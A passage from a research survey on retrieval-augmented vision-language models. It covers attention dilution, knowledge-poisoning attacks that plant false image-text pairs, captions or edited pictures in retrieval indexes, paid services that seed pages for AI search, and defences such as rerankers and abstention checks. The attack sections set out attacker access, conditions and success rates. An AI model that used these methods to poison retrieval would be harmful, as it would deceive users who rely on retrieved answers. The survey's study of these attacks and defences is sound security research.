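To decide between the diagnoses, researchers could vary attention to the image and to the answer's words separately, using the same model and prompts. If the main problem is lost visual attention, restoring it should correct answers that the passages made wrong. If the main problem is that the model neglects the text, more attention to the answer's words should help with questions the model could not answer on its own. The main problem may differ from question to question. ALFAR's approach looks risky for counterfactual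 passages, because a false sentence such as "The dam at Aldmere Reservoir is 67 metres high" is just as relevant to the question as the true one.

### Correct answers abandoned after retrieval

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, use "recorruption" for cases where a model abandons a correct answer after receiving accurate context. In two of their three tests, however, the accurate text sits among distractors. For chest X-rays, they placed the true report in the middle of five retrieved reports. For satellite images, they combined one gold paragraph with four distractors. The third test pairs photographs of people at work with a gender-neutral description of the profession and checks whether the model's pronouns match the person's labelled gender. That description is accurate but does not contain the answer.

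The degradation rate is roughly the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when retrieved text is added. It was 13.6% for MedGemma 4B on X-rays and about 25% for SkySenseGPT 7B on satellite images. MedGemma's average score still rose from 63.8% to 66.3%, because retrieval corrected more errors than it caused. SkySenseGPT's average score fell from 68.9% to 65.7%.

Jung and Wang also measured how concentrated the visual attention was. They rescaled the weights on the image to add up to 1, giving Â, and calculated

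S = 1 − H(Â) / log N,

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are, and N is the number of image tokens. S is 1 if a single token receives all the visual attention and 0 if every token receives the same amount. Dilution alone would leave S unchanged, but S fell when they added text. This supports the claim by Zhao and colleagues that text changes how attention is distributed within the image.

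But the image's share and S were about the same whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. Jung and Wang infer that the model was effectively blind to the image in both cases and that many correct answers were "positional coincidences". MedGemma's answers, for example, overlapped most with the end of the retrieved text, and the model did best when the evidence was there. A simpler explanation is that weaker visual attention is a side effect of longer prompts and rarely decides the answer. Models do not always favour the end of the text, since *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias towards the beginning.

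Jung and Wang's remedy, BAIR, adjusts attention just before the model produces the first word of its answer:

1. Run the model without passages and record the image's share M and the concentration S.
2. Run it with passages and rescale the image tokens' scores until S returns to the recorded value.
3. Add a constant δ to each of these scores so that the image's share returns to M.
4. Lower the scores of text near the beginning or end of the prompt if that part receives unusually high attention.

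The constant in step 3 is

δ = ln(M / (1 − M)) + ln T − ln V,

where T and V are the totals of e^(s_j) for text and image tokens. In the earlier example, M = 0.6, T = 90 and V = 60, which gives δ ≈ 0.81 and restores the image's share from 40% to 60%. A further setting controls how far the scores move towards this target.

BAIR cut MedGemma's degradation rate from 13.6% to 8.4% and raised its average score to 68.3%, slightly above MAD-RAG's 68.0%. However, the share of errors that retrieval corrected also fell, from 28.0% to 24.3%, so the model lost some of the benefit of the reports. BAIR's best setting moved the attention scores only halfway to the target, which suggests that the model needed some of the diverted attention to read the text.

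On satellite images, BAIR raised SkySenseGPT's accuracy only to 66.3%, below its score without documents. LongLLMLingua, which shortens the passages beforehand, raised it to 70.0%. Shortening the passages may have helped by removing misleading content, since four of the five were distractors. It would also have increased the image's share of attention, so the comparison does not rule out attention as a cause.

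### True and false captions of equal length

Basavaraj and Chandel largely avoided the problem of length by comparing attention on the same GIB-200K question with a true caption and with a false one. The table shows how the image's share of attention changed when the caption was false. The last column, AUROC, measures how well a low image share predicts that the model will follow the caption.

| Model | Change, all layers | Change, late layers | AUROC |
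|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | +1.2 points | +3.8 points | 0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | +1.3 points | +3.9 points | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | +0.6 points | +1.1 points | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | −0.5 points | −1.0 points | 0.77 |

Three of the four models attended slightly more to the image when the caption was false. A false caption therefore does not generally mislead these models by drawing attention away from the image. The two models with the largest increases are also the two whose fitted evidence weights favour the image.

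Among questions with false captions, however, a model was more likely to follow the caption when the image's share was low. AUROC values ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. AUROC is the probability that the image's share was lower on a question where the model followed the caption than on one where it followed the photograph. Chance would give 0.5, so these values show a clear association with many exceptions.

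Low attention to the image may cause a model to follow the caption, but the association could have other explanations. If the bus is small or badly lit, the model might both attend to it less and rely more on the caption. The model might also adopt the caption's answer in an early layer and then attend less to the image. The figures combine questions about objects, colours and spatial relations, so differences between these types could explain part of the association. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion.

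Changing the model's attention while keeping the photograph, question and caption the same can separate some of these explanations. If raising the image's share of attention changes the answer from "orange" to "red", the difficulty of the photograph cannot explain the change. BAIR comes closest to such a test. In an experiment with MedGemma, restoring visual attention without penalising any text reduced the degradation rate, so attention probably affects some answers. But that experiment used real medical reports, and neither Jung and Wang nor Zhao and colleagues tested passages written to state a false answer. Researchers could use GIB-200K's false captions to test this, raising and lowering the image's share by a few points and checking whether an equal shift towards background tokens has less effect.

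## What changes when an attacker plants the passage or image?

An attacker who plants a false passage has to get it into the prompt before it can mislead anyone. The tests in GIB-200K and QIMG-7 skip this step.

### Retrieval and persuasion

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, state two conditions for a successful attack. Let Q be the user's photograph and question, P the poisoned entry, A the false answer that the attacker wants, and f the retriever's encoder. The retrieval condition is

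sim(f(Q), f(P)) > sim(f(Q), f(D)) for every genuine entry D,

which means that the poisoned entry outranks everything else in the index. The generation condition is

M(Q, P) = A,

where M is the vision-language model. In other words, the model gives the attacker's answer when the poisoned entry is its only evidence.

The retrieval condition is stricter than necessary when a system fetches several entries, because an entry ranked third can also reach the prompt. The generation condition may be too lenient, because a real prompt might also contain gold evidence.

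The counterfactual passage about a 67-metre dam at Aldmere might easily persuade a model, but only if the search retrieves it. Liu and colleagues tested this with an index of 481,782 image-text pairs from InfoSeek. When they planted false descriptions with matching pictures and did nothing else to influence the search, the retrieval rate was 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 94%, compared with 96% without an attack.

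An attack's overall success is therefore roughly a product:

P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer | retrieved).

### What the attacker can change

In Poisoned-MRAG and *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds complete image-text pairs to the index. In MM-MEPA, the attack described in *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026), the attacker is limited to captions, tags and descriptions, as on a shopping site that controls its photographs but accepts text from sellers. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, an edited picture with no false text.

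Two other attacks aim only to make answers worse, not to produce a particular false answer. In *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters the user's photograph and leaves the index unchanged. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents M3Att, in which the attacker plants entries in medical indexes without knowing what users will ask.

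| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access to the system | Knows the question? | Models that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PoisonRAG | Image-text pairs | Ranges from none to full | Yes | LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat |
| Poisoned-MRAG | Image-text pairs | None, or the retriever | Yes, and has the user's photograph | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and six others |
| MM-MEPA | Text attached to images | None | Yes | BLIP-2, LLaVA |
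| Vis-Poison | Images | None | Yes | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four others |
| HV-Attack | The user's photograph | Full access to the retriever | Yes | BLIP-2, LLaVA |
| M3Att | Image-text pairs in medical indexes | A sample of the index; the retriever in some tests | No | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and three others |

### Planted image-text pairs

Ha and colleagues used text questions from WebQA and MultimodalQA, a benchmark that draws on text, tables and images. They kept only the questions that LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat both got wrong without documents. In the targeted attack, the attacker plants one pair for each question. The table gives LLaVA's results on MultimodalQA when the system retrieved one entry and had no reranker.

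| | No attack | Attacker has no access | Attacker has the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the true entry | 83.2% | 53.6% | 8.8% |
| Search returns the planted entry | – | 36.0% | 88.8% |
| Model answers correctly | 59.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% |
| Model gives the attacker's answer | – | 22.4% | 56.8% |

The attack got the planted pair retrieved for 88.8% of the questions but produced the intended answer for only 56.8%. If all of those answers came from retrieved entries, LLaVA followed the planted pair 64% of the time when it was retrieved, compared with 62% for an attacker with no access to the retriever. Access therefore made the planted pair much more likely to be retrieved but hardly changed how often LLaVA followed it.

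A reranker that read the captions as well as the images lowered the planted entry's retrieval rate from 88.8% to 74.4% when the attacker had access to the retriever, but raised it from 36.0% to 55.2% when the attacker had no access. This is probably because the false captions closely match the questions, so a model that judges relevance tends to rank them highly.

On WebQA, the system retrieved two entries. With access to the retriever, the attacker got the planted pair into the prompt 99.8% of the time, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0% of the questions. Ha and colleagues suggest that a true entry beside the false one helped the model recover. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the system retrieved only 10.9% of the true entries in that test.

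Ha and colleagues' untargeted attack uses an entry that is irrelevant to every question but scores as relevant to all of them. When the attacker had full access to the retriever, reranker and model, one such entry cut accuracy on WebQA from 21–26% to 0.0–0.6%. On MultimodalQA, accuracy fell from 46–59% to 1.6–23.2%, depending on the set-up. The entry was designed to make the model reply "sorry", so the attack mainly deprives users of correct answers rather than giving them convincing false ones.

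The search still returned about half of WebQA's true entries during this attack, so the model failed on many questions despite having gold evidence. When the attacker planted five entries and had access only to the retriever, the search returned none of the true entries, yet accuracy stayed between 13% and 15%. In these attacks, controlling the model's response reduced accuracy more than removing the evidence did.

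Poisoned-MRAG had higher success rates, but its setting favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues planted five pairs for each of 50 questions per dataset, and the system retrieved three entries, so the planted pairs could fill all three places and nearly always did. This resembles the adversarial condition in VLM-DeflectionBench, except that in Poisoned-MRAG all the distractors support the same false answer.

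One version of the attack pairs a false description with a copy of the user's own photograph. Across eight models, it produced the attacker's answer for 98% of the InfoSeek questions on average, and accuracy fell from 94% to 2%. Another version uses a picture that matches the false description, which would look less suspicious to a human moderator but requires access to the retriever. It succeeded 90% of the time, but its success rate dropped sharply when the system retrieved more than five entries, because the results then had to include genuine ones. The success rate of the copied-photograph version stayed above 80%.

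### False captions and edited pictures

MM-MEPA's highest success rate, about 91%, was on MultimodalQA with SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the model. Even before the attack, SigLIP found the true entry for only 15.2% of the questions, so the planted caption rarely had to compete with the true entry. SigLIP with LLaVA gave 73%, and the other six combinations gave 37% to 53%. On WebQA, success rates ranged from 24% to 67%.

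Some of the reported attack successes are probably coincidences. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears word for word in the planted caption, whether or not the search returned that caption. With SigLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, the search returned 11.4% of the planted captions, but the success rate was 25.4%. The drop in accuracy is a more reliable measure. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy on WebQA fell from 38.3% to 7.9%, so false captions clearly do serious harm in some systems.

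Vis-Poison is the most informative about recent models. Its questions are written in text but concern visible facts, such as how many toes a rooster has. Liang and colleagues edited a real picture so that one detail supported a false answer, then added it to an index of everyday photographs. The system gave the model only the highest-ranked picture. With 30,000 photographs in the index, the attack succeeded on 40% to 65% of the questions, depending on the retriever, the model and the photograph collection.

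GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer 70.1% of the time when it received the edited picture. The weakest search ranked that picture first for 57.2% of the questions, so the expected success rate is 0.572 × 0.701, or about 40%, which is close to GPT-5.4's lowest measured rate of 41%.

Even on questions that the models answered correctly without a picture, the edited picture led them to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average. The type of edit mattered more than the choice of model. Colour changes succeeded 86.9% of the time and layout changes 53.9%, while the six models' averages ranged only from 68.1% to 73.1%.

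These rates leave out failed edits. The editing procedure produced a usable picture for about 73% of the questions, and Liang and colleagues tested the attack on a sample of those.

Giving the models three retrieved pictures instead of one lowered the average attack success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%. The edited picture already ranked first in all 180 test cases, so these figures exclude cases where it was not retrieved. The other two pictures came from a general photograph collection and probably did not show the fact in question. A genuine picture of the same subject might help more.

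### Altered photographs and unknown questions

In HV-Attack, imperceptible changes to the user's photograph make the search return genuine but irrelevant entries. On OK-VQA, the share of questions for which at least one of the top five passages contained the answer fell from 74.6% to 31.8%. BLIP-2's answer score fell from 41.3 to 28.8, and LLaVA's from 63.3 to 54.2.

The attack alters the photograph one way for the retriever and another way for the model that answers. A user normally uploads one file, which both receive. The retrieval result could still apply to such an upload, but the loss in answer quality may overstate what a single altered photograph can do.

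The medical attack has a smaller average effect, partly because its attacker knows less. Yang and colleagues planted 40 image-text pairs, less than 1% of each index, with false but clinically plausible findings. Performance across five models and several tasks fell by 8.78% on average.

The average drop in score is small partly because many searches did not return a planted entry. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, GPT-5 scored 73.2% when the index had no planted entries and 65.1% under attack, averaged over two retrievers, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. On the questions where the search returned a planted entry, it scored 50.0%, below its 61.3% without retrieval. These questions may be harder than the rest, but the gap suggests that the model had little resistance to false evidence in its prompt.

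### Defences against planted entries

Liu and colleagues tested several defences against Poisoned-MRAG. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after each defence, usually against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | Copied photograph | Matching picture | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | 98% → 95% | 94% → 74% | Not reported |
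| Remove duplicate images | 98% → 54% | 94% → 94% | Not reported |
| Search by image only | 100% → 85% | 95% → 60% | 95% → 35% |
| Search by text only | 100% → 40% | 95% → 75% | 95% → 15% |
| Search by each and merge the results | 100% → 85% | 95% → 65% | 95% → 60% |
| Purify every image | 96% → 92% | 88% → 22% | 82% → 70% |

No defence worked well against both versions of the attack, and every defence whose effect on normal use was measured reduced accuracy there. Purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove hidden changes, also took about 23 hours on four high-end processors. The purification results come from OVEN, a benchmark for recognising entities, and the rest come from InfoSeek. The three changes to the search were tested on only 20 questions.

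Duplicate removal left one planted pair among the three retrieved entries. The attack still succeeded on 54% of the InfoSeek questions and 78% of the OVEN questions, so one planted pair was often enough.

Checks for agreement between an image and its caption performed badly in other tests. Ha and colleagues set such a check to flag 5% of clean entries, and it caught none of the planted ones. A detector that looked for odd wording or signs of image tampering caught 7% to 10% of the targeted entries but only 3% to 4% of the untargeted ones, a lower rate than for clean entries. Edemacu and Shokri found that false captions matched their images about as well as true captions did. This is unsurprising because an attacker can easily make an image and its caption convey the same falsehood.

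Yang and colleagues also tried filtering by image-text agreement and removing unusual clusters of images or texts. These filters barely changed how often the search returned planted entries.

A forgery detector blocked 3.9% of Vis-Poison's edited pictures. A text check that included web-based fact-checking blocked 22.8% of their captions, which seldom mentioned the altered detail. The same check frequently blocked false captions from MM-PoisonRAG. Comparing a claim with outside sources may therefore catch false text that a check for internal agreement lets through, but it misses a falsehood that appears only in the picture. Luo and colleagues tested no defences against HV-Attack.

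### How realistic are the attacks?

A planted entry is less likely to rank first in a larger index. In Vis-Poison, when GPT-5.4 wrote the captions used for search, the edited picture ranked first for 89.1% of the questions among 1,000 COCO photographs and 72.0% among 30,000. Even the larger collection is easy for the attacker, because few everyday photographs show the same subject as the edited picture, whereas an encyclopedia would have genuine pictures of the bird or building that the question is about.

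Poisoned-MRAG used a much larger index, but its search was unusually accurate. Without an attack, the search found the right entry for every test question, whereas image search on Encyclopedic-VQA left the correct article out of its top 20 results about half the time. The attack still succeeded against this stronger search, which suggests that better retrieval alone won't keep poisoned entries out.

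Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the question. Yang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but it seems more realistic for common questions, such as which brand of a product to buy. The attacker may not need the exact wording, since MM-MEPA remained about as effective when the researchers reworded the questions.

An attacker is less likely to know the photograph than the question. They could guess that visitors will ask about the height of the Aldmere dam, but they would not have the photograph a visitor is about to take. Liu and colleagues reworded their questions but kept the photograph the same, so their results don't show how well the attack would work with a new photograph of the same place.

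Among the models tested, BLIP-2 and the LLaVA models are far behind current systems, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old. Vis-Poison and M3Att show that newer models remain vulnerable, though neither tests the latest generation. MM-PoisonRAG, MM-MEPA and Vis-Poison use written questions without a user photograph, so they do not show whether a model would notice a conflict between the planted entry and what the user can see.

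### Planted pages in text search

Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns text search rather than visual question answering. Companies already sell services, known as generative engine optimization, that try to influence what AI systems cite and recommend. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) identified 13 providers. The researchers bought one inexpensive service and traced the process from payment to a published page to a citation in an AI search answer. One purchase does not establish a success rate, but it shows that an outsider can meet the retrieval condition in a working system. In March 2026, a Chinese broadcaster also reported on planted product pages aimed at text search.

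Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted false content into saved results from real searches, so their test assumes that the attacker's content has already reached the results page. They used their framework, SearchGEO, to test 13 models on 308 cases each, based on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models differed in which kinds of manipulation misled them.

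In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let ten AI agents run their own searches over 72,039 clean pages and 770 poisoned ones. The agents became worse at recognising bad evidence when several poisoned pages seemed to confirm one another. Defensive prompts made the agents check more, but this rarely led them back to a sound answer.

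GPT-5.5, a fairly recent model, shows a similar weakness. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), one of the ten documents in the prompt was manipulated, and GPT-5.5 used it as a source in 45% of its answers. A safety prompt reduced this to 36%, but also made the model use less of the genuine evidence. The paper's own defence reduced it to 5% with little loss of genuine evidence. Using a document as a source is a broader measure than repeating a false claim, so the 45% is not directly comparable with the success rates of the image attacks.

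## Does checking or filtering retrieved evidence help?

Filtering works best on passages about the wrong subject, because a program can compare a passage's subject with the question's. Passages that make false claims about the right subject are much harder to filter out. Some checks catch them, but the system then has to find the answer elsewhere or decline to answer.

Even crude filtering can help. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, keeping only the top passage from a CLIP search worked better than applying MAD-RAG to five.

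### Relevance and truth

According to *QKVQA* (2026), typical relevance filters encode the question and the passage separately, then compare the two embeddings. The passage's embedding is therefore the same for every question and can't emphasise the sentence most relevant to a particular one. Newer filters use a vision-language model to examine the passages, and one of these, ReflectiVA, analyses every passage from the top five articles. *ReAG* (2025) combines filtering with a reasoning step and gives better answers than earlier methods on Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek.

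Designers must choose how much retrieved evidence to send to the filter. The system in *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* (2025) sends every section of image search's top-ranked article, plus the best sections of five articles from other searches. A wider pool is more likely to include the gold evidence, but it also contains more distractors. In video search, *Reason to Contrast* (2026) found that a larger pool could make a small reranker's results worse, probably because of the added distractors.

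Developers can train a reranker on hard negatives. *UniHEAR* (2026), a reranker for visual question answering, uses the loss

L = −ln[ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ_n e^(s_n/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the score of the correct section, s_n is the score of the nth hard negative, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss shrinks as the correct section pulls ahead. Because the hard negatives come from articles about the wrong entities, this training should help a reranker put the Aldmere article above the Carrow one. It provides no practice in choosing between two passages about Aldmere.

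If one passage gives a dam's height as 42 metres and another gives it as 67, even a perfect relevance scorer would score them equally. A reranker could favour the correct passage only if it had learned the height in training or had other evidence.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) tested a standard text reranker, BGE-reranker-large, on false passages written by a language model. The table gives the average position of each kind of passage among 24 candidates, where 1 is the top.

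| Kind of passage | Medical questions | Astronomy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Replaces the answer with a wrong one | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Mentions the answer but denies it | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Makes a similar claim about another subject | 3.5 | 9.6 |

Both kinds of false passage about the right subject ranked above the gold passage on average. The language model wrote them from a sentence that answered the question, so they may address the question more directly than a research abstract does. An attacker can exploit this advantage, as in MM-PoisonRAG, where reranking helped the planted entries.

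Some researchers now test whether rerankers can reject false passages as well as irrelevant ones. In *SciRerankBench*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2025) mixed ten counterfactual passages with 90 ordinary candidates for each science question. Human raters gave the counterfactual passages 4.75 out of 5 for their potential to mislead. Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek don't test the ability to reject false passages, because most of their distractors are true statements about the wrong subject.

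### Finding the page with the answer

A later filter can't recover gold evidence that the retriever missed. MuKA often missed it on RETINA, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues in which each photograph shows something the gold article mentions, but not the article's main subject. Photographs in older benchmarks do show the main subject, which allows what Lee and colleagues call a "visual shortcut". On Encyclopedic-VQA, for example, MuKA kept nearly 90% of its performance when it searched with the photograph alone.

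MuKA scores a document D against a query Q with

s(Q, D) = Σ_i max_j sim(q_i, d_j).

Each q_i is an embedding of part of the photograph or question, and each d_j is an embedding of part of the article's text or picture. The formula finds the most similar d_j for each q_i and adds up those similarities. The cycleway article matches the words of the question, but its only picture does not show the reservoir, so the reservoir's own article can score higher on the photograph.

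MIMIR, Lee and colleagues' successor to MuKA, adds pictures of the other things an article mentions, 4.3 on average. The cycleway article can match both parts of the query once it has a picture of the reservoir attached. The table compares the two retrievers when VILA-13B answers from the top five results. Only half of RETINA's test set has gold articles that also appeared in training.

| Test set | Gold article in top five: MuKA | MIMIR | Answer score: MuKA | MIMIR |
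|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETINA, seen articles | 20.8% | 43.2% | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| RETINA, unseen articles | 8.6% | 36.9% | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | 64.9% | 65.8% | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| InfoSeek | 51.7% | 53.3% | 41.0 | 43.2 |

MIMIR also ranked gold articles above distractors about the pictured object, whereas MuKA tended to rank them below. In 78% of the cases where MuKA retrieved such a distractor, the gold article was not in the top five, so a reranker given only those five results could not have corrected the error.

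The improvement depends on what the extra pictures show. When Lee and colleagues instead gave MuKA cropped and mirrored copies of each article's main picture, its recall on unseen articles fell from 8.6% to 6.3%. They also added text about the related things to PreFLMR, a retriever that indexes only text, which raised its recall on unseen articles from 11.1% to 14.7%. But its recall on InfoSeek fell from 40.7% to 27.3% because the extra text made other articles look relevant.

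Even MIMIR failed to rank the gold article in the top five for more than half of RETINA's questions. VILA-13B scored about 70 with the gold article and 32 with MIMIR's results, so better retrieval could still help a lot. But MIMIR only measures resemblance, so it would match a page that gives a false height just as well as one that gives the true height.

### Choosing between three answers

Eletter and colleagues leave the retrieved evidence as it is and choose between answers. Their best-scoring method on QIMG-7, Field-Selector, works as follows:

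1. Generate a parametric answer, an answer from the retrieved text, and a full answer from the text and image together.
2. Give a model the question, the passages, the image's caption and other metadata, and the three answers. It labels the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and recommends an answer.
3. If the label is conflicting, weak or suspicious, use the parametric answer.
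4. Otherwise, use the text-only or full answer if the model recommends it. For any other recommendation, use the parametric answer.

The model that makes these judgements is not given the image itself. A simpler method, TextTrust, uses no images. It labels the passages without access to any candidate answers, then uses the text-only answer if the passages seem trustworthy and the parametric answer if not. A third method, Answer-Consensus, picks the answer whose wording is most similar to that of the other two.

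The table shows results with GPT-4o mini in every role. A score of 1 means trusted evidence fully supports the answers, and the balanced score is the average of the first two columns. Each number is an average over clean and polluted images.

| Method | True text | False text | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric answer | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text-only answer | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Full multimodal RAG | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
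| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

Field-Selector scores 0.027 lower than full RAG on true text but 0.261 higher on false text. Answer-Consensus hardly helps, presumably because two of its three candidates rely on the same false passages and can outvote the third.

Field-Selector's balanced score is only 0.015 higher than TextTrust's (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.036), so the two may be equally good overall. Field-Selector is more clearly ahead on true text, by 0.045 (interval 0.015 to 0.080).

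Six other models used as judges also preferred Field-Selector to full RAG on a sample of 512 answers, so its large gain does not depend on one automatic judge. In a smaller check, a human rater scored Field-Selector at 0.750 on false text and full RAG at 0.406.

### Where the gain comes from

When the retrieved text was false, Field-Selector used the parametric answer 98.9% of the time, so it worked by ignoring the retrieved evidence. It scored slightly lower on false text than a system that always ignores the evidence (0.751 against 0.765). Its advantage over such a system comes from true text, where it used the text-only answer 74.9% of the time and the parametric answer 19.1%.

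Field-Selector can only be as good as the model's memory. On LongFact, one of the four datasets in QIMG-7, the parametric answers scored 0.951 in the false-text condition and Field-Selector scored 0.958. On questions asking for short biographies, the scores were 0.641 and 0.628. In one case, an image carried the false claim that William Post invented the microwave oven. Field-Selector rejected the claim, but its parametric answer had the wrong birth date, and the automatic judge still gave it full marks.

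VLM-DeflectionBench is a much harder setting for this method because it consists of questions that four models could not answer unaided. GPT-5's truthfulness score comes to −30.6 with only distractors in the prompt. If a filter removed every distractor and the system used GPT-5's parametric answers instead, the score would fall to −51.1. Declining every question would score zero, so deflection is the only safe response to bad evidence when the model doesn't know the answer.

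QIMG-7 also makes false text relatively easy to reject, because the five rewritten passages for each question probably contradict one another. An attacker could avoid such contradictions by planting five entries with the same false answer. The text is also either all true or all false, so a system loses nothing by discarding all of it when it detects a falsehood. A real search might return the gold passage alongside a counterfactual one, and Field-Selector would then discard both.

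These methods sometimes discard good text even when no passage is false. Soft-Conductor, a variant that can also compose a new answer, received usable passages about an Ernst & Young report along with an irrelevant image caption. It fell back to the parametric answer, which provided no information about the report.

### Weak judges and extra cost

Field-Selector needs a model that can recognise unreliable text. Eletter and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, using each one both to judge the evidence and to generate the answers.

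| Model | Full RAG, true text | Full RAG, false text | Field-Selector, true text | Field-Selector, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.881 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.880 | 0.504 | 0.861 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.845 | 0.287 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.748 | 0.255 |

Field-Selector made Llama's answers worse when the retrieved text was false, probably because the model treated false passages as trustworthy. Qwen's scores were almost the same with true and false text, which suggests that it usually gave the answer it would have given without retrieval and so lost much of the benefit of good passages. None of the four models is recent, and a current model might assess the evidence better.

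Field-Selector makes four model calls per question, while full RAG makes one. Eletter and colleagues estimate that, at GPT-4o mini's prices, Field-Selector costs $1.14 per thousand questions and full RAG costs $0.56. TextTrust would make two calls per question and cost $0.23 per thousand, because it processes no images. TextTrust therefore seems like better value for text-heavy questions like those in QIMG-7.

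### Comparing answers with and without documents

Basavaraj and Chandel tested a check that does not require judging the retrieved evidence. The model answers each GIB-200K question twice, once with the retrieved captions and once from the photograph alone. If the answers differ, the system can abstain, use the photograph-only answer, or use whichever answer the model is more confident in.

The table shows the effects of falling back and abstaining. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy, and coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers when it abstains on disagreements.

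| Model | Fall back: false caption, clear photo | Fall back: true caption, blurred photo | Abstain: coverage with false caption | Abstain: accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | +19 | −53 | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | +30 | −47 | 52% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | +43 | −48 | 39% | 81% |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | +44 | −51 | 35% | 66% |

Falling back to the photograph-only answer whenever it disagrees with the answer based on retrieved passages has the same result as turning retrieval off. When the two answers agree, the system is already returning the photograph-only answer.

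Whether that helps depends on how often the captions are false. With clear photographs, InternVL3 gains 19 points from ignoring a false caption but loses about 20 from ignoring a true one. If a share π of captions is false, it breaks even when

19π = 20(1 − π),

which gives π ≈ 0.51. More than half of the captions would have to be false before falling back helped. For LLaVA-1.6, which follows false captions more readily, the break-even share is about 31%.

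Models give far fewer wrong answers if they abstain whenever their answers with and without the caption differ. With a false caption, this cuts InternVL3's wrong answers from 46% to about 11% of all questions, while correct answers fall only from 54% to about 51%. LLaVA-1.6's wrong answers fall from 68% to about 7%, while its share of correct answers hardly changes. Few correct answers are lost because a model that resists the false caption tends to give the same answer without it.

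When the caption is true and the photograph is heavily blurred, the check makes the models decline many questions they would otherwise answer correctly. They answered 95% to 97% of these questions correctly without the check, but with abstention they answered only 46% to 51% of them. The problem persists with clear photographs, because the models often need a true caption to answer correctly. InternVL3's accuracy with and without captions implies that it would decline between a fifth and a third of questions with a clear photograph and a true caption.

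Keeping the more confident answer avoids the worst losses. It gained 11 to 22 points when the caption was false and lost 3 to 9 when the caption was true and the photograph was blurred. Of the three policies, it is the most reasonable for a system that must always answer.

Basavaraj and Chandel say the check requires no extra work because they already run every question without documents in their benchmark. A working system would usually have to generate that second answer just for the check. The check is also poorly suited to questions that require outside knowledge, because disagreement between the two answers may only mean that retrieval supplied new information. A model that cannot give the height of the Aldmere dam without documents will change its answer when given the gold passage, just as it would when given a false one.

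### A trained filter for abstention

Won and colleagues trained a separate filter for text-only RAG. They call a set of documents "unanswerable" if it lacks the answer, and "distracted" if it contains the answer along with at least one misleading document. The filter, a classifier with 149 million parameters called the Sieve, estimates the probability that a set is distracted. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system declines to answer without running the larger model, the Sage. Otherwise the Sage, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for this task, answers or declines for lack of evidence.

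On 491 medical questions, this system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for DTA-chatQA, an earlier language model trained to abstain. It answered 86.2% of the answerable questions and was right on 46.0% of those it answered, compared with 91.4% and 50.9% for DTA-chatQA. It therefore gave roughly 46 correct answers instead of 54, a small loss for 179 fewer errors. On another dataset, the average time per question fell from 756 to 380 milliseconds.

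The overall measure, system accuracy, also counts every appropriate refusal as correct. Only 116 of the medical questions were answerable, so a system that refused every question would score 76%, higher than Sieve and Sage's 68%. A second measure, macro-F1, avoids this problem by giving equal weight to recognising answerable, unanswerable and distracted sets. Sieve and Sage had a macro-F1 of 0.766, against 0.367 for DTA-chatQA.

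VLM-DeflectionBench defines success differently. When the prompt contains both gold evidence and distractors, Moratelli and colleagues want the model to answer, while Won and colleagues want the Sieve to reject the set. Rejection is sensible if two documents give different heights for the same dam and nothing shows which is right, but it is too cautious if the second document is about Carrow, because a careful reader could ignore it.

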